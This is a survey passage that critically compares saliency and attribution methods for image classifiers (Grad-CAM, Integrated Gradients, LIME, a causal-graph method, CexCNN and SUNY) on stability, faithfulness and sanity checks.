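*On the stability, correctness and plausibility of visual explanation methods* (Xu-Darme, Benois-Pineau and colleagues, 2023) includes Fake-CAM, a map that is the same for every image, in a comparison on 50 photographs with a ResNet50. The map has a low score in the top left corner and a high score everywhere else. Its local Lipschitz estimate was 0.00, against 0.01 for Grad-CAM, 0.64 for plain gradients and 0.90 for Integrated Gradients. Of the nine methods, it had the worst result on deletion but the best on average drop, because multiplying an image by a map of nearly all ones hardly changes it. A stability score therefore needs to be reported with a faithfulness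 score on which a map that ignores the image cannot do best.

They also propose a stability measure that a constant map fails. It treats each map as a linear prediction of how the class logit will change near the image, and checks whether the predictions from two nearby images agree halfway between them. Fake-CAM scored 3.70 on this measure, where lower is better, and every real method scored below 0.6. When they chose the nearby images to lower the class logit as much as possible, Integrated Gradients scored best (0.24), ahead of plain gradients (0.39) and Grad-CAM (0.59). The spread between images was larger than these gaps, so the order is uncertain, but Grad-CAM no longer had the clear lead it had on the Lipschitz estimate.

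Smoothing a map by averaging over nearby inputs has a similar effect to averaging the two pixels, and it has a formal guarantee. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of SmoothGrad is at most G/(2σ), where G is the network's largest gradient and σ is the spread of the added noise, so doubling σ halves the bound.

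Smoothing can make a map more stable without making it less faithful. Yeh and colleagues measured infidelity, the mean squared error between the change in output that a map predicts and the actual change. On ImageNet, smoothing lowered the maximum sensitivity of gradients multiplied by the image from 1.16 to 0.59, and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.93 to 0.48. Infidelity fell by 0.01 in both cases. Sarpong and Commey conclude that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, and that the tension is between describing the classifier at one image and describing its average behaviour on nearby images. But the most faithful map in Yeh and colleagues' experiment was also the least stable, with a maximum sensitivity of 1.33. It was built to minimise infidelity when square patches are removed, and its infidelity on that test was 0.04, compared with 0.23 for smoothed Integrated Gradients.

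### Counting only unchanged predictions

If a little noise changes the prediction from "cat" to "dog", the map for the noisy image explains a different class score. A faithful map should change in this case, but a stability score may wrongly count the change as a fault. Keeping only the altered images that have the same predicted class as the original avoids this error. Agarwal and colleagues included this condition in their formulas in 2022.

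A classifier can process two similar inputs differently even when it predicts the same class for both. Agarwal and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane and found nearby points with the same predicted class but very different internal activations. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. An engineer debugging a classifier may want to see every quirk, including responses to background noise that vary from image to image. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the picture needs the evidence that the classifier uses consistently.

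In the largest study to apply the filter, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (April 2026), Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar tested four methods on four networks: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They used 40,000 images from ImageNet, 10,000 from CIFAR-10 and up to 30,000 from MS COCO, a set of everyday scenes. They altered each image in five ways: a rotation of 15 degrees, a shift of 20 pixels, a 50% increase in brightness, random noise and strong JPEG compression. For the pairs that kept their class, they compared the two maps using structural similarity (whether local patterns match), rank correlation and the overlap between the 100 highest scores. The table gives the ImageNet results; higher values mean greater stability.

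| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientShap | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The rescaling converts correlations from a range of −1 to 1 to a range of 0 to 1, so two unrelated maps would score about 0.5. On the original scale, the average correlation is 0.93 for Grad-CAM but only 0.21 for Integrated Gradients, 0.16 for LIME and 0.14 for GradientShap, so the last three methods barely preserved their ranking of the pixels. The averages fell in the same order on all three image sets, and Grad-CAM came first for every network on every set.

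Grad-CAM's lead comes in large part from its low resolution. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its grid of 7 by 7 cells absorbs small disturbances, as in the two-pixel example. The rotated and shifted images favour coarse maps even more, because the comparison is pixel by pixel and apparently doesn't realign the second map with the first. A detailed map that correctly followed a shifted object would score lower, while a broad blob would still overlap with its original position.

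The study has other weaknesses. The networks kept their ImageNet classes for CIFAR-10 and received a new, apparently untrained output layer for COCO, so "the same prediction" means little on those two sets. The reported percentages of pairs that survived the filter also contradict one another. In one table, the highest survival rate for any network and image set is 0.6% for shifts, 9.0% for brightness, 11.7% for compression, 88.1% for rotation and 94.4% for noise. The average for ImageNet therefore cannot exceed 41%, but the next table gives it as 63.3%. The gap between Grad-CAM and the rest is wide enough that it is probably real. Finer results, such as rotation disturbing maps more than noise does, are less certain.

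### Does stability belong to the method or the network?

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that the choice of method matters more than the choice of network. The average gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients was 0.21, while switching networks changed any one method's score by at most 0.09.

Other results from 2026 make this hard to accept as a general rule. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods on eight networks, measuring stability by maximum sensitivity. Grad-CAM and its relatives had limited stability on transformers whose attention spans the whole image. ViT-B/16, on which the April study ranked Grad-CAM first, has this design. Attention rollout, which multiplies a transformer's attention matrices layer by layer, was consistently stable on these transformers but located objects poorly. Its formula doesn't use the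 class score, so it gives the same map for every class, which removes one reason for a map to change.

In a July 2026 position paper, *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting argue that a stability claim based on one attribution method cannot support a general conclusion about a network, because each method computes a different quantity. They trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes. For two refinements of Grad-CAM, they measured stability as the overlap between the areas highlighted before and after each network was fine-tuned. They used only the 2,430 of 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

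| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 appears the most stable under LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++. ResNet50V2 ranks last under both, so Elangovan and Ting overstate the change when they call it a complete reversal. The network mattered more than the method in this experiment, as scores differ by up to 0.31 between networks and by at most 0.14 between methods. The small difference between methods is unsurprising because LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are closely related. It is also unsurprising that the April study found a large gap between Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, which are very different methods.

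The experiment also changes the network's weights rather than the image, so it does not measure stability under small input changes. A faithful map should change if fine-tuning has altered the evidence that the network uses. The experiment still supports naming both the network and the method with any stability score, as does the disagreement over Grad-CAM on transformers.

### Variation between runs

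LIME, RISE and GradientShap rely on random samples, so they can give different maps for the same image and network. *Green LIME* (2025) describes this as the most frequent criticism of LIME. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but a different seed could still give a different map.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) measures how much LIME's rankings vary by running it several times on one image and averaging the rank correlation over all pairs of runs. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, ran LIME ten times on each of 100 ImageNet photographs and used Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings agree and 0 when there is no agreement. Standard LIME scored 0.889, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 if there are no ties. Variants that fill the hidden superpixels with realistic generated content scored 0.852 and 0.723,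 so a more natural fill did not make the rankings more repeatable.

This is far above the 0.16 that LIME scored in the April study after a change to the image. The networks differed, and one figure is for rankings of superpixels while the other is for rankings of pixels, but random sampling is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The segmentation is a more likely cause, because LIME divides each image into superpixels separately, and a small change to the image can move their borders.

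Random variation also distorts the local Lipschitz estimate, especially when the change to the image is small. Suppose two runs on an identical image give maps that differ by 0.05. This difference alone produces a ratio of 0.5 at an input distance of 0.1, and a ratio of 5 at a distance of 0.01. This may be why SmoothGrad, which should be more stable than plain gradients, did worse in the experiment by Xu-Darme and colleagues (2.99 against 0.64). They averaged over only ten noisy copies per map and changed the images very little. Taking more samples reduces the problem slowly, since halving the random error in RISE's scores takes four times as many masks.

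### Maps that are stable because they ignore the network

An edge detector, like the one Rieger and Hansen used as a control, would look very stable even though it ignores the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) designed the parameter-randomisation test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to expose attribution methods that do the same. The test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and compares the map after each step with the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network's decisions should change.

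Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed on ImageNet and on smaller image sets. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that sets negative values to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when all the network's weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies these maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

The result for Integrated Gradients depends on whether the signs of the scores are counted. With signs, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as randomisation began, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found the same after randomising just the last layer. Without signs, the correlation stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were randomised. This is because the method multiplies the accumulated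 gradients by the difference between the image and the reference, which keeps the shape of the bird whatever the network computes. When Yeh and colleagues randomised the last layer of a ResNet-50, the correlations for gradients and Integrated Gradients, smoothed or not, were 0.10 to 0.18 with signs and 0.57 to 0.62 without.

Passing the test proves little, because a method that used the weights as the seed for a map of random numbers would also pass. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement. *SUNY* (2023), a causal method, passes it, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) applies a weight-randomisation check to five standard methods.

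Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that failing the test may prove little either. The digit is the only object in an MNIST image, so the correct map for a trained network highlights it, and a random network's map may highlight it too. The two maps then look alike even if the method is sound. In causal terms, the task influences both the trained network and the test images, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that it confounds the effect of the network on the map.

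They therefore built tasks in which only part of the image determines the right answer. In one, half of the MNIST digits were missing their lower half, and the network had to detect which ones. In another, some images contained an added rectangle or circle, and one network learned to name the digit while a second learned to identify the added shape. A third used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, only one of which determined the label. On all of these tasks, both Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the last two, Guided Backpropagation also highlighted the correct object.

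The evidence consists of example maps, not averages over many images, but it is enough to show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Still, "confounding" seems too strong a word for the problem. Adebayo and colleagues set the weights themselves, so their comparison is a proper experiment for any one task. Yona and Greenfeld found that the size of the effect varies from task to task. The original result still holds for ordinary photographs, where a user cannot tell from a Guided Backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything.

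## Intervening on a network's weights: the causal-graph method

Ahmad and colleagues claim that their method, which intervenes inside the network, beats standard attribution methods on both stability and faithfulness. For each class, the method cuts connections between neurons, keeps the neurons that the class score depends on, and joins them into a graph. It then uses those neurons' responses to an image to make the attribution map. The method is clearly more stable than the standard ones, but the published comparison doesn't show that the interventions are the reason.

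### Finding the neurons behind a class

Their running example is LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. It has two convolutional layers (conv1 and conv2) followed by three fully connected layers (fc1, fc2 and fc3), in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the layer before. The final layer, fc3, has one output per digit. A node of the graph is a single neuron in a fully connected layer or a whole feature map, also called a channel, in a convolutional layer. To build the graph for the digit 3, the program takes images of 3s and works down from the output:

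1. It multiplies the weight from one fc2 neuron to the output for 3 by a factor β, which is zero by default, and leaves all other weights alone.
2. It runs every image through the altered network and the original one. The treatment effect is TE = ŷ(βw) − ŷ(w), where w is the original weight and ŷ is the logit for 3.
3. It tests whether the average effect over the images differs from zero, using a two-sided t-test with a threshold of 0.05. In their preprint, Ahmad and colleagues used a z-test, which gives nearly the same answer with 100 images.
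4. It labels the neuron critical if the effect is significantly negative, harmful if it is significantly positive, and neutral otherwise.
5. After testing all of fc2, it moves down to fc1. For each fc1 neuron, it cuts all the connections to critical fc2 neurons at once and repeats the test. It then does the same for conv2 and conv1.

Ahmad and colleagues show the resulting graphs for the digits 3 and 8. The table lists the number of critical nodes in each graph, along with layer sizes taken from the usual LeNet design.

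| Layer | Nodes in the layer | Critical for 3 | Critical for 8 | Critical for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc2 | 84 | 13 | 14 | 5 |
| fc1 | 120 | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| conv2 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| conv1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The two digits have the same critical nodes in conv1 but mostly different ones in fc1 and fc2. This is plausible because early layers tend to detect simple strokes and edges that many digits share.

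Step 5 can label a neuron "critical" even when removing it would raise the logit. Suppose the logit for 3 is 2A − 3B, so neuron A is critical and neuron B is harmful. On a typical image, A is 1.5 and B is 0.8, and a neuron D in the layer below contributes 0.5 to each. The program cuts only the connection from D to A, which lowers the logit by 1, so it labels D critical. Removing D entirely would also lower B by 0.5, and the logit would instead rise by 0.5.

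Measuring the logit also has a drawback. A neuron that adds 2 to every class's logit has no effect on the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Cutting this neuron still lowers every logit by 2, so the test would label it critical for every digit.

### From the graph to a map

Once the graph is ready, the program computes a response for node i in layer l + 1 of a new image:

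s_i = (1/J) Σ_j f(w_ji, a_j)

The sum runs over the J critical nodes in layer l that connect to i. Here a_j is the activation of node j on this image, and f applies the weights w_ji. In a convolutional layer, f is a convolution, so s_i is a small map of where the filters respond. For the digit 3, conv2 has eight of these maps, with responses at different parts of the digit. To compare their method with others, Ahmad and colleagues combine the maps of all the critical nodes in the last convolutional layer.

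The interventions affect the map only through the choice of nodes. The program intervenes beforehand, on other images of the class, and then just runs the network forward on the new image. The formula also ignores the sizes of the effects, so a node whose removal lowers the logit by 5 counts no more than one whose removal lowers it by 0.05.

Grad-CAM also combines feature maps from the last convolutional layer, but it weights them by gradients computed for each image, whereas the causal-graph method selects nodes in advance and gives them equal weight. Ablation-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, is even more similar to the causal-graph method because it removes each feature map in turn and bases the weights on how far the class score falls. Both are natural baselines for the causal-graph method, but the comparison includes neither.

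### The published comparison

Ahmad and colleagues tested LeNet on MNIST, ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and four networks on ten ImageNet classes. The four were ResNet18, ResNet50V2, the smallest ConvNeXt and MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones. They used one part of each validation set to find the graphs and another to test the maps.

Every experiment compares the causal-graph method with six others: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, GradientShap, the gradient multiplied by the input, DeconvNet and Excitation Backprop. DeconvNet and Excitation Backprop send a modified signal back through the network instead of the true gradient. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments add occlusion, while the ImageNet experiment adds RISE and Guided Backpropagation.

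They measured stability by adding random noise with a mean and spread of 0.1 to each image, repeating this ten times, and taking the largest local Lipschitz estimate. They measured faithfulness with IROF. They published the results as bar charts without exact values, so the table gives only the order.

| Experiment | Local Lipschitz estimate (lower is better) | IROF (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
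| MNIST, LeNet | Causal graph lowest | Causal graph about level with Excitation Backprop, above the rest |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | Causal graph lowest | Causal graph about level with Excitation Backprop, above the rest |
| ImageNet, four networks | Causal graph lowest | All nine methods comparable |

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that their method is "the only one satisfying the highest stability and faithfulness". This is defensible if a tie for first counts as "highest", but the ImageNet results don't support their broader claim that the explanations are more faithful than those of standard methods.

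It isn't clear that the ImageNet maps beat a random order. The IROF axis has marks only up to 60, which is within the range of scores that Rieger and Hansen report for random orders on their own ImageNet networks. But the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the fill that Ahmad and colleagues seem to use should lower IROF for every method. Testing a random order under the same settings would have shown how much the maps contributed.

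They also take the differences in IROF between networks as evidence that ConvNeXt is more trustworthy than standard convolutional networks. But Rieger and Hansen's random-order scores differed by 18 points between networks, so a network's IROF can depend heavily on how it responds to damaged images, regardless of which explanation is being scored.

### Is the stability due to the layer?

ResNet18's last convolutional layer has a grid of 7 by 7 cells for a standard ImageNet image, while most of the competing methods score individual pixels. This coarse grid reduces the effect of small disturbances, as it does for Grad-CAM, and the causal-graph method also averages over many filters. It would therefore probably have a low Lipschitz estimate even if the program had chosen the nodes at random.

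Ahmad and colleagues find the graph once from validation images and use it for both the original and noisy versions of an image, so only the activations can differ. Integrated Gradients and the other gradient methods recompute everything from each noisy image. A fixed selection of neurons is an advantage for someone who wants consistent explanations, but part of the stability comes from using many images of the class, while the competing methods use only one.

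The scale of the maps may also affect the Lipschitz estimate. Ahmad and colleagues normalise their maps for display but don't state whether they normalised them for the stability test. They ran the tests with Quantus, a software library of explanation metrics. In Quantus, normalisation is off by default for a related measure, maximum sensitivity.

Noise with a mean and standard deviation of 0.1 moves an image of n values by about √(0.02n) ≈ 0.14√n. A map with at most n scores, all between −1 and 1, can change by at most 2√n. The ratio of map change to image change therefore cannot exceed about 14 for an image of any size, yet the axis of their ImageNet chart extends to 1,000. Unless much of that axis is empty, either some maps kept their raw scale or the calculation departed from the published formula. Raw scales could have helped or hurt the causal-graph method, so its lead could be larger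 or smaller than reported.

In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) developed a way to compare methods at the same layer. They treated the early part of a network as fixed preprocessing and applied each method to the rest, so that Integrated Gradients, for example, scored the cells of a feature map instead of pixels. They joined four photographs of different classes into a two-by-two grid and measured the fraction of the positive attribution for a class that fell on that class's photograph, which would be 0.25 for a uniform map.

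At the pixel level, the gradient methods placed positive scores almost as often outside the right photograph as inside it. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input performed about as well as Grad-CAM. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same trend across seven networks. They attribute it to the task being easier at the last layer, where a map covers only the final part of the network.

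Blurring alone can have a similar effect. Rao and colleagues used a VGG11 and grids of 448 by 448 pixels, and smoothed pixel-level maps from Integrated Gradients over a window 257 pixels wide. The smoothed maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM did at the last layer. Smoothing also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same images.

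These experiments show that the choice of layer can account for a large apparent difference between methods. They measured localisation, though, so they don't prove that Integrated Gradients would match the causal-graph method's stability at the same layer. A fair stability test would apply all the methods to the last convolutional layer, enlarge and normalise the maps in the same way, and also try the response formula with randomly chosen nodes. If random nodes did as well as critical ones, the causal analysis would add nothing to the map's stability.

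Ahmad and colleagues could give good reasons to use the method, but these wouldn't show that the interventions make its maps stable. They could say that they ran each competitor in its usual form, as a user would, and that a user benefits from a stable map whatever makes it stable. They could add that the last convolutional layer is a common choice for such maps.

### A test with known wrong answers

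Rao and colleagues also designed DiFull, a test in which some attributions are certainly wrong. The network processes each of the four photographs in a grid separately, with a separate copy of the final classification layers for each. The class score for the top-left photograph therefore cannot depend on the other three, and any attribution to them is an error. The top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, which exposes methods that highlight everything resembling the class.

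Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input were almost perfect at the pixel level, because the gradient for a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. Occlusion also did well. RISE gave noisy results for about half of the images, since a random mask that shows the relevant photograph also shows parts of the others. Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class, because it applies a single weight to each whole feature map, including places that had no influence on the score.

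The causal-graph method would probably make the same mistake, because it selects nodes for the whole class and shows their responses wherever they occur. If the two photographs were identical, their filter responses would be identical too, although only one could affect the score. Ahmad and colleagues didn't run such a test. DiFull itself cannot determine which pixels inside the right photograph deserve the credit.

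### Excitation Backprop as a competitor

The tie with Excitation Backprop on MNIST and CIFAR-10 is weaker evidence for the causal-graph method than it appears, because Excitation Backprop's maps hardly depend on the later layers or on the class. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) shows that this comes from the method's backward rule, which starts with the class score and divides it among the neurons of the layer below in proportion to their positive contributions, ignoring negative ones. Repeating this over many layers gradually removes the information about where the signal started.

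Suppose each layer has two neurons. Neuron 1 passes 70% of its score to neuron 1 in the layer below and the rest to neuron 2, while neuron 2 passes 40% to neuron 1 and the rest to neuron 2. If the whole score starts at neuron 1, the share at neuron 1 is 0.70 after one layer and 0.61 after two. If it starts at neuron 2, the shares are 0.40 and 0.52. The difference is multiplied by 0.3 with each layer. After five layers it is 0.002, so the final map is nearly the same for both classes.

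Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on real networks using 200 images. For the affected methods, the maps for the correct class and a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for other methods. DeconvNet shares Guided Backpropagation's insensitivity to the later layers, which has a somewhat different cause. Three of the eight competitors on ImageNet therefore have a known defect. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, a 2025 paper, interprets such maps more favorably, as representing the input information that a network uses rather than a score for each input.

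Images in MNIST and CIFAR-10 usually contain one object, so a map can score well on IROF by highlighting that object for every class. The tie may mean that the causal-graph method is no better at identifying evidence for a particular class, or that IROF cannot detect the difference on these images.

In some of their examples, Ahmad and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that the network had misclassified, such as a white wolf labelled a lion, and made each map from the graph for the true class. The maps highlighted a region belonging to the distracting class. They interpret this as the reason for the mistake, but a method that highlighted the most conspicuous object for every class would produce the same maps. Comparing two maps of one photograph, made from different classes' graphs, would help to distinguish these explanations, but they report neither this comparison nor a test with randomised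 weights.

### What the significance test can establish

At a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty tests of channels with no effect will still come out significant. The last convolutional layer of ResNet18 has 512 channels. If none of them mattered to a class, the program would still flag about 26, and about half of these would have negative effects and enter the graph as critical. Ahmad and colleagues state that their procedure controls this kind of error but give no formula for a correction.

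The opposite problem arises in the last hidden layer, where hardly any neuron has an effect of exactly zero. Cutting a neuron's connection to the class output changes the logit by −w × a, where w is the connection's weight and a is the neuron's activation. With ReLU, a is never negative, so the effect has the same sign on every image that activates the neuron, and even a tiny effect becomes statistically significant with enough images.

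For example, if cutting one neuron lowers the logit by 0.0005 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.0002, then 100 images give a t-value of −25. This is extremely significant statistically, but the change is negligible for a logit of 12. Cutting another neuron might lower the logit by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. Its t-value is only about −1.7, so the program would leave it out, even though it matters a lot on some images. The map gives all the selected nodes equal weight, so no later step corrects for this.

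In the supplementary material, Ahmad and colleagues write that the test takes into account the mean and variance "over all possible changes in one subgraph", which suggests that it might work differently. If this means that they compare each node's effect with those of the other nodes in the layer, a tiny but consistent effect would not be enough to make a node critical. This would help to explain why the graph for the digit 3 keeps only 13 of the 84 neurons in fc2. But whether a node is critical would then depend on the size of the other nodes' effects, and the test would differ from the one in the main paper, whose null hypothesis is an effect of zero.

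### Do the same neurons recur?

To check reliability, Ahmad and colleagues repeated the procedure 1,000 times, weakening connections instead of cutting them. They drew β at random from narrow ranges between about 0 and 0.5. Between 98% and 100% of the nodes appeared in every run, so the researchers concluded that the signals in the graphs are trustworthy.

In the last hidden layer, however, this result follows from the arithmetic if the images stay the same. The effect of an intervention there is (β − 1) × w × a, so changing β multiplies the effects on all images by the same number. Suppose cutting a connection changes the logit by −2, −3 and −4 on three images. The mean is −3 and the standard deviation is 1, so t is about −5.2. Halving the weight instead changes the logit by −1, −1.5 and −2. This halves both the mean and the standard deviation, so t stays the same.

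Lower layers aren't exactly linear, so the high recurrence there is somewhat more informative. But a node that got into the graph by chance would also tend to recur, because the images are the same. Recovering the graph from different images would be a better test. Ahmad and colleagues describe changing only the strength of the intervention.

### Masking the critical neurons

Another experiment masked the critical neurons in each layer, starting with those that had the largest effects, and measured accuracy on the class concerned. Accuracy dropped drastically in all four ImageNet networks before 20% of the critical neurons were masked. ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 were the most sensitive. Masking half of the critical neurons removed at most 3.8% of a network's neurons on average, which suggests that the class depends on a small part of the network.

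They didn't include a control with the same number of random neurons. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) shows how useful one can be. It estimates Shapley values for the 17,216 filters of an Inception-v3 network by removing them in many different combinations. Removing the 20 filters with the highest values reduced ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 8%, while removing 20 random filters didn't change it.

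This makes it plausible that the causal-graph method would also beat a random selection, but doesn't prove it. If the share of the network removed grows in proportion to the share of critical neurons masked, masking a fifth of them removes up to 1.5% of the network. In Inception-v3, that would be about 260 filters, or 13 times as many as Ghorbani and Zou removed. Removing that many filters at random might also reduce accuracy.

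Ghorbani and Zou also checked that their class-specific filters mattered mainly to one class. They first excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. Removing the top 40 remaining filters for a class, such as zebras or carousels, then severely damaged the network's ability to recognise that class but left its overall accuracy intact. Ahmad and colleagues report accuracy only for the class they are trying to damage. Since the digits 3 and 8 share all their critical nodes in conv1, masking those nodes might affect every digit.

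How a neuron is removed also matters. Ghorbani and Zou replace a filter's output with its average over many images, so that later layers still receive typical values. Cutting connections doesn't ensure this. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (August 2026) reviews evidence that interventions inside a network can mislead. In one case, an intervention changed a model's behaviour through a direction in its activations that the unaltered model didn't use.

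Testing one neuron at a time can also miss two filters that do the same job, because when either is removed the other compensates. Ghorbani and Zou found single removal less effective than Shapley values for identifying class-specific filters. In their preprint, Ahmad and colleagues argue that their approach reduces the problem of correlated neurons, but they don't compare it with Neuron Shapley. Melander, Alaoui and Liu (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, analyse groups of hidden neurons that contribute together, which may be a more suitable unit than single neurons.

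Ahmad and colleagues also propose repairing a network by masking the neurons they call harmful, and report that this improves predictions for the chosen class. However, a neuron that lowers the score for 3 may be useful, for example because it detects the closed loops that distinguish an 8. Masking it could help the network recognise 3s but make it worse at recognising 8s. In a similar repair, Ghorbani and Zou report that removing a few filters from a gender classifier raised its accuracy on Black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%, with only a small loss on the original test data.

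### The cost of a graph

Ahmad and colleagues measured how long it took to build one class's graph from 100 images on a workstation with a 16-core processor and an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card.

| Image set | Network | Time per class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 23 s |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 27 s |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet18 | 32 min 13 s |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt, smallest version | 19 min 3 s |
| ImageNet | ResNet18 | 34 min 37 s |
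| ImageNet | MobileNetV2 | 44 min 6 s |
| ImageNet | ResNet50V2 | 2 h 54 min 1 s |

At these rates, graphs for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about 24 days for ResNet18 and 121 days for ResNet50V2 on one such machine. The times for MobileNetV2, ResNet50V2 and ConvNeXt already include a shortcut: the program skips the 10% of weights in each layer whose size is closest to the average, because Ahmad and colleagues consider them likely to be similar. But weights of similar size can carry very different signals, so the program may skip some that matter.

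Once a graph exists, making a map takes little more than one run of the network, while Integrated Gradients and RISE each need far more. The method could therefore save computation for someone who needs many explanations for a few classes. Anyone who retrained the network would have to rebuild the graphs, because its weights would change.

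## Necessary and sufficient filters and feature maps: CexCNN and SUNY

The causal-graph method uses interventions only to choose neurons, and every neuron it keeps counts equally in the map. CexCNN and SUNY instead turn the measured effects into weights. Like Grad-CAM, both add up the weighted feature maps of the last convolutional layer. The main difference is that Grad-CAM gets its weights from gradients, while CexCNN and SUNY get theirs by removing something and running the network again. Comparing them with Grad-CAM is therefore a fairly direct test of causal weights against gradient weights.

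### CexCNN: weighting filters by responsibility

In *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018) built a causal model of a trained network and used it to estimate each filter's influence on the predictions, but they produced no maps. Debbi (2021) added maps in *Causal Explanation of Convolutional Neural Networks*. Debbi's method, CexCNN, treats filters as possible causes of a decision under Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's theory of causation. According to a review, *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), CexCNN assigns each filter a degree of responsibility for the decision and projects these degrees back onto the image to calculate how much blame each region gets. The regions with the most blame are the explanation. Debbi also used the ranking of filters to shrink networks by pruning the least important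 ones.

*Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) gives the standard definition of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before removing the part alters the outcome. Suppose two filters both detect a bird's beak and either is enough to produce the class. Removing one changes the outcome only if the other is also removed, so k is 1 and each filter has responsibility 1/2.

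The drawback is that responsibility counts changes without measuring how large their effects are. Suppose the network keeps its decision as long as the class probability is above 0.5. If removing one filter lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.45, and removing another lowers it from 0.9 to 0.05, both filters have responsibility 1.

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) uses a simpler definition. A filter is causal if removing it alone lowers the class probability from P to P′, and its score is P − P′. This score measures the size of that effect but not the effect of removing several filters together, so both beak filters would count as non-causal.

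A very confident prediction can appear to have no causes under this definition. Debbi altered ImageNet photographs with the Basic Iterative Method, an attack that changes an image in many small steps until the network misclassifies it. On a VGG16, none of the altered images had a causal filter, which let Debbi detect the attack every time. Debbi interprets this to mean that the images lack the features of the predicted class. The softmax function may explain the result better. With two classes and logits of 20 and 0, removing a filter that contributes 3 to the first logit changes the probability by less than one ten-millionth. When Debbi doubled the strength of another attack, its images also lost their causal filters, as one would expect if the stronger attack had raised the network's confidence.

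### Necessity and sufficiency in SUNY

In *SUNY*, Xuan, Deng and colleagues object that CexCNN considers only whether a filter is necessary. Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretations*, had found that some attribution methods were better at identifying necessary parts and others at identifying sufficient ones, and that no method was always best at both. SUNY makes a separate map for each. For a group F\* of the filters F in a layer, it defines

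E_N(F\*) = [p(F) − p(F \ F\*)] / p(F)

E_S(F\*) = p(F\*) / p(F)

where p is the class probability with only the filters in brackets active. E_N is the fraction of the probability that disappears when the program removes the group, and E_S is the fraction that remains when it keeps nothing else.

The program calculates both values for each filter individually. It then makes one shortlist of the most necessary filters and another of the most sufficient ones. Within each shortlist, it estimates each filter's Shapley value by sampling groups of the others. These values become the weights, and filters outside the shortlist get a weight of zero. It then adds up the weighted feature maps, drops negative values and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

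Suppose a layer has three filters. A and B both respond to a bird's head, and C responds to its wing. The class probability is 0.8 when C and at least one head filter are active, 0.4 with only head filters, 0.2 with only C, and 0 with none.

| Quantity | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E_N of the filter alone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| E_S of the filter alone | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of E_N, all three filters | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
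| Shapley value of E_S, all three filters | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Necessity weight, if only C is shortlisted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sufficiency weight, if A and B are shortlisted | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

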